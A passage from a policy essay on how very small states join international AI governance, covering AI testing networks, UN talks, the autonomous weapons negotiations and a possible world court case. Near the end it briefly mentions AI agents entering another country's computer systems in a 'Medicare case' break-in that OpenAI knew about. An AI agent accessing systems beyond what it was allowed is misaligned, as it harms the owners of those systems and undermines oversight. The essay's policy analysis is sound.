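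The international network of AI safety institutes is much harder to join than the UN's Dialogue. It grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the EU and ten countries backed: the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Kenya joined when the network began work that November. In late 2025 the members renamed it to stress measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

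No very small state appears to belong to the network in its own right. Estonia, Malta and Cyprus have an indirect route through the EU, and Timor-Leste has one through Singapore, its partner in ASEAN. A plausible reason to keep the network small is that its members compare technical tests, and a government without testers would have little to compare. But a small state can contribute speakers of its language, whom the large members lack.

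Timor-Leste could give Singapore what it needs to add Tetum to the network's next testing exercise with less than three weeks of one person's work. The 2025 exercise used about 600 prompts in each language and tested two models. At 100 prompts a day, a translator could prepare a Tetum set in six working days. Checking the two models' 1,200 answers at two minutes each would take another 40 hours. The health ministry would learn more about chatbots in Tetum from the results than it has from any declaration so far.

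In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He also promised to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. A small state could benefit from training or cheap computing even without its own testers. Before joining, it should find out what members pay, whether the help is tied to Chinese suppliers, and who can see any data it shares. It should ask the same questions about offers from the United States, the European Union or Australia.

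Timor-Leste is not publicly known to have joined the Chinese organisation, but it took part in the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou in April 2026, according to de Sousa's *Timor-Leste participates in the 9th Digital China Summit to strengthen digital cooperation* (2026). Its representative was António Ramos da Silva, its delegate to the Macau Forum, which promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries. He attended a forum on the digital economy and an exhibition, and visited technology companies. Sending him was economical because he already worked in Macau, but he went more to look at products than to discuss rules.

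### Does a seat bring influence or expertise?

Zulu, the UN's coordinator in Jamaica, makes the usual argument for taking part, which is that countries like Jamaica will otherwise have to live with rules they had little part in writing. Chua and colleagues make a similar case for Southeast Asia, which they consider under-represented in discussions of AI safety. UNDP's Wignaraja and Altangerel argue more specifically that Pacific delegates can explain things AI developers have not considered, such as a community's right to keep sacred knowledge out of any database. This is the most persuasive form of the argument because it gives other governments a reason to listen that doesn't depend on a country's size.

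The summits offer only weak evidence that a seat builds expertise. Singapore is the only small island developing state that endorsed all four main texts, and it also belongs to the safety institutes' network. But it already had regulators, researchers and testing tools before Bletchley, which is probably why it got those seats. The gains are much harder to find for the 11 other small states that joined Estonia in New Delhi. Vietnam had passed a binding AI law two months before that summit and did not endorse the declaration.

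Seats have also become less scarce, so each is worth less. Singapore was one of eleven signatories to the leaders' declaration in Seoul, while Suriname was one of 92 signatories in New Delhi. A delegation that says nothing specific in a group that large will have no effect on the text. It may still make useful contacts, which can matter a great deal to an administration with two AI specialists, but it could also make contacts through a video call or a week's course.

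Very small governments should therefore choose meetings by what an official can bring back for colleagues to use. Suppose Timor-Leste has 30 working days a year for global AI meetings. It could spend 15 on the Tetum test with Singapore, five on the UN Dialogue through its mission in New York, five on the working groups for the Geneva summit, and five on follow-up, which busy delegations tend to skip. After each meeting, the official would write down one thing a colleague can use, such as a test result, a phone number or a funding application with a deadline. If a meeting produces nothing to write down for two years running, the ministry should stop attending and spend those days on its incident contact instead.

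## Have small states changed any international AI rules?

Small states have shaped how the UN discusses AI and helped bring a treaty on autonomous weapons closer, but their efforts have not yet led to a binding international rule on AI. How much credit they deserve depends on the definition of small. States with five to ten million people, such as Costa Rica and Austria, have drafted texts and run negotiations, while those with about 1.5 million or fewer have mostly hosted meetings, signed statements and voted.

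### How small states gain influence

*Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) describes how small states have got what they wanted in international talks. The table lists successes from that study and adds the conditions under which each method tends to fail.

| Method | A success | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on a few issues | Costa Rica became expert in small arms and led talks on the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty | The expert leaves, or companies keep the necessary facts secret |
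| Act and vote together | Small islands have coordinated their climate positions since 1990 | One opponent can block a decision, or members want different things |
| Chair negotiations | Singapore presided over the talks on the law of the sea | Others think the chair is biased, or large states have ruled out any compromise |
| Supply legal expertise | Nicaragua won a case against the United States in 1986 | The loser ignores the court, as the United States did when it never paid |
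| Use moral standing | Small islands, which emit under one percent of greenhouse gases, won a fund for climate damage | People dispute the harm, or those responsible don't mind criticism |

Singapore supported the study, and most of the cases in it are successes, so it is a better guide to what small states can do than to how often they do it. The political scientist Diana Panke found that smaller states are generally less active in General Assembly negotiations, largely because they have fewer staff.

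Two of the methods work less well for AI than for climate. A small state can hire a climate scientist who uses the same public data as everyone else, but AI companies keep much of what they know about their models private. Islanders can also show visitors a flooded village, while harm from AI is much harder to see.

### Autonomous weapons: who led and who followed?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed them for 13 years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, but a few opponents blocked the proposal.

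Costa Rica then tried to build support region by region. In February 2023 it hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments, whose Belén Communiqué called for a binding treaty. The United States had just proposed a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the communiqué as significantly stronger than the other joint statements of those weeks. That May, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Sierra Leone and Uruguay were among the 14 sponsors of a draft treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

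CARICOM, the Caribbean bloc, followed with a two-day conference in Trinidad. On 6 September 2023 its members called for the "urgent pursuit of an international legally binding instrument", according to CARICOM. The bloc's crime and security agency organised the conference with two campaigning groups, Stop Killer Robots and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. Campaigners therefore probably supplied some of the expertise that Caribbean foreign ministries lacked. Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, also took part, according to InDepthNews' *Caribbean Moving Against Killer Robots*. Sierra Leone hosted a similar meeting for West Africa in April 2024.

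Austria drafted the first UN resolution on these weapons, and a General Assembly committee approved it two months after the Trinidad conference. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The Assembly has considered a new resolution each year since.

| Year | Votes in favour in committee | Votes in favour in the full Assembly |
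|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 | No vote reported by early December |

The committee would still have approved the 2023 resolution by at least 150 votes to 5 without CARICOM's 14 UN members, and by at least 124 to 5 without any of the World Bank's 40 small states. Support has barely grown since then, and the United States voted for the first resolution but against the third.

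The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. These talks were more useful to small states than the resolution's large majority, because most CARICOM members have never joined the weapons convention and so have no say in its decisions in Geneva. But a state still needs a delegate present to vote in New York. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists five countries whose votes in the full Assembly raised the total from 161 to 166, including Grenada, a CARICOM member, and Eswatini.

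The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution mentions the spread of autonomous weapons to "non-State actors", but this is poor evidence that CARICOM changed the text. In Trinidad, governments stressed the danger that these weapons could reach criminals and terrorists, but members of the weapons convention had already agreed in 2019 to consider the risk that terrorists would acquire them.

The Caribbean campaign also seems to have lost momentum. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 members of the convention said a draft text was ready for negotiations. Iceland, Montenegro and Nauru were among them, but no CARICOM member was. Kiribati and Samoa, which do not belong to the convention, supported the statement as observers, and Caribbean states could have done the same. The largest jump in support came during one week in March 2026, when a group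 of African states and others joined. The number of states supporting negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 that week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Sierra Leone's conference may have helped prepare for this, though it had taken place two years earlier.

### The Geneva decision

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Four of them have fewer than ten million people, but none has fewer than 1.5 million. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

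On 21 November, governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on how opponents weakened the text. "Elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any member can still block it.

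Without the conferences that Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago hosted, their regions would probably not have had common positions in 2023. Those positions made it harder to dismiss a treaty as a project of European governments and campaigners. Other countries, including Austria and Brazil, led most of what followed. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, chaired the expert group and led the drafting of its text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Very small states supported these efforts, but there is no public sign that any of them changed the November decision.

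### Small states in the chair

Costa Rica, El Salvador and Estonia have all helped run UN talks on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the 2025 negotiations that created the UN's scientific panel and yearly Dialogue on AI, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue in July 2026. Sweden and Zambia, both members of the Forum of Small States, had earlier led talks on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments promised to set up both bodies. Estonia is the only one of these countries on the World Bank's list of small states.

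Chan Valverde, the ambassador who had been at the CARICOM conference, represented Costa Rica. She had also presided over a UN conference on small arms in 2024. Her career shows that a government with few diplomats can specialise, though it may depend heavily on one of them.

A chair's main power is to write the next draft. In June 2025, the chair and her Spanish colleague told governments that their second revision combined members' edits with their own "bridging proposals" (United Nations, 2025). The third revision, three weeks later, contained several changes that could help small states. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists a limit of two panel members per nationality and meetings that alternate between Geneva and New York. The limit guarantees at least 20 nationalities on the 40-seat panel, and alternating the meetings helps governments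 that have diplomats in only one of the two cities.

Both changes stayed in the final resolution, but it isn't clear who proposed them. Any developing country might have wanted the same things, and a chair who openly favoured her own government would soon have lost the others' trust. Comparing the drafts therefore shows that small states gained from the changes, but it doesn't show that Costa Rica caused them. Governments' written edits would be better evidence of who did.

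The drafts also show the limits of a chair's power. The third revision would have had governments begin work on a separate resolution on AI governance before a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact (United Nations). The weaker version that the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025 gives the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue the task of finding "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. That is still a larger task than El Salvador and Estonia had, so small states have good reason to care who the co-chairs are.

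The final stage was difficult for small missions to follow. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day in New York, which was 2 a.m. on 19 July in Dili, to object. A diplomat without standing instructions on AI could hardly have got an answer from the capital in time.

### Could small states take AI to the world court?

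Pacific islanders have already used the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, to strengthen their position on climate change. Law students at the University of the South Pacific proposed the idea in 2019, and Vanuatu's government took it up. A similar case on AI would have five steps:

1. A group of governments drafts a legal question. Vanuatu worked with a core group of 18 countries.
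2. The General Assembly votes to send the question to the court. Abstentions do not count, so Serbia's question about Kosovo's independence passed in 2008 with 77 votes in favour, 6 against and 74 abstentions.
3. Governments submit written arguments and speak at hearings.
4. The judges give an advisory opinion, which is not binding.
5. Governments and campaigners use the opinion in negotiations and in national courts.

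The Assembly sent Vanuatu's question to the court in March 2023, and the judges answered unanimously in July 2025. They found that countries have legal duties to protect the climate, and that a government can be responsible if it fails to regulate companies under its control. The second finding is especially relevant to AI because private companies develop most of it.

The first two steps would be feasible for AI. Pacific leaders already agree on AI principles, and they could seek votes through the Forum of Small States, though its members do not vote as a bloc. The fourth step is much less promising. On climate, the judges could interpret several treaties that almost every country had joined, and they could rely on decades of agreed science about the harm. AI has no comparable global treaty. A Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024 covers human rights, democracy and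 the rule of law, and binds only governments that ratify it.

The court can answer some questions without a treaty on the subject. In 1996 it gave an opinion on nuclear weapons, relying partly on the general laws of war, although no treaty banned the weapons worldwide. But the judges could not decide whether using them would be illegal when a country's survival was at stake. A broad question about whether frontier AI is lawful could easily get an even less useful answer.

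A narrow question would have a better chance. In its first case, decided in 1949, the court held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because Albania must have known about the mines in its waters and did not warn the ships. Small states could ask whether a government has a similar duty to make its AI companies warn a country when their agents enter its systems. The comparison is imperfect because, in the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the break-in but the US government may not have. Governments also disagree about how such old rules apply to computer networks. If the court said no, small states could be worse off, because companies would quote the answer in later negotiations.

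Suing a powerful state directly is even less realistic, because the court needs both sides' consent. In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction and could ignore the cases, and the judges dismissed the other three. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it.

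### Can powerful states simply ignore the rules?

Sceptics argue that none of this matters much, because a few governments and companies control frontier AI and can ignore rules that small states write. The autonomous weapons talks support this view, because many countries wanted binding rules and did not get them. If those countries write a treaty outside the convention, the main military powers probably won't join it.

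The ban on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, shows that such a treaty can make a weapon less respectable without stopping countries that think they need it. In 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiations on cluster munitions in the same forum, according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. When that failed, Norway, which then had fewer than five million people, started separate talks, and over 100 governments adopted the ban in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016. But Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war, the United States sent Ukraine a supply in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

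The sceptics are therefore mostly right about rules that would take away something a powerful state considers vital. Their argument is weaker for rules that are easy to follow. OpenAI has already sent warnings about its agents though no international law required it, so a 72-hour deadline would mainly make it send them sooner. The American and Chinese governments would have little reason to fight such a rule, and companies that sell to governments would find it embarrassing to refuse. Small states could make much more progress by using their votes and their few experts to push for that deadline than for a general treaty against dangerous AI.
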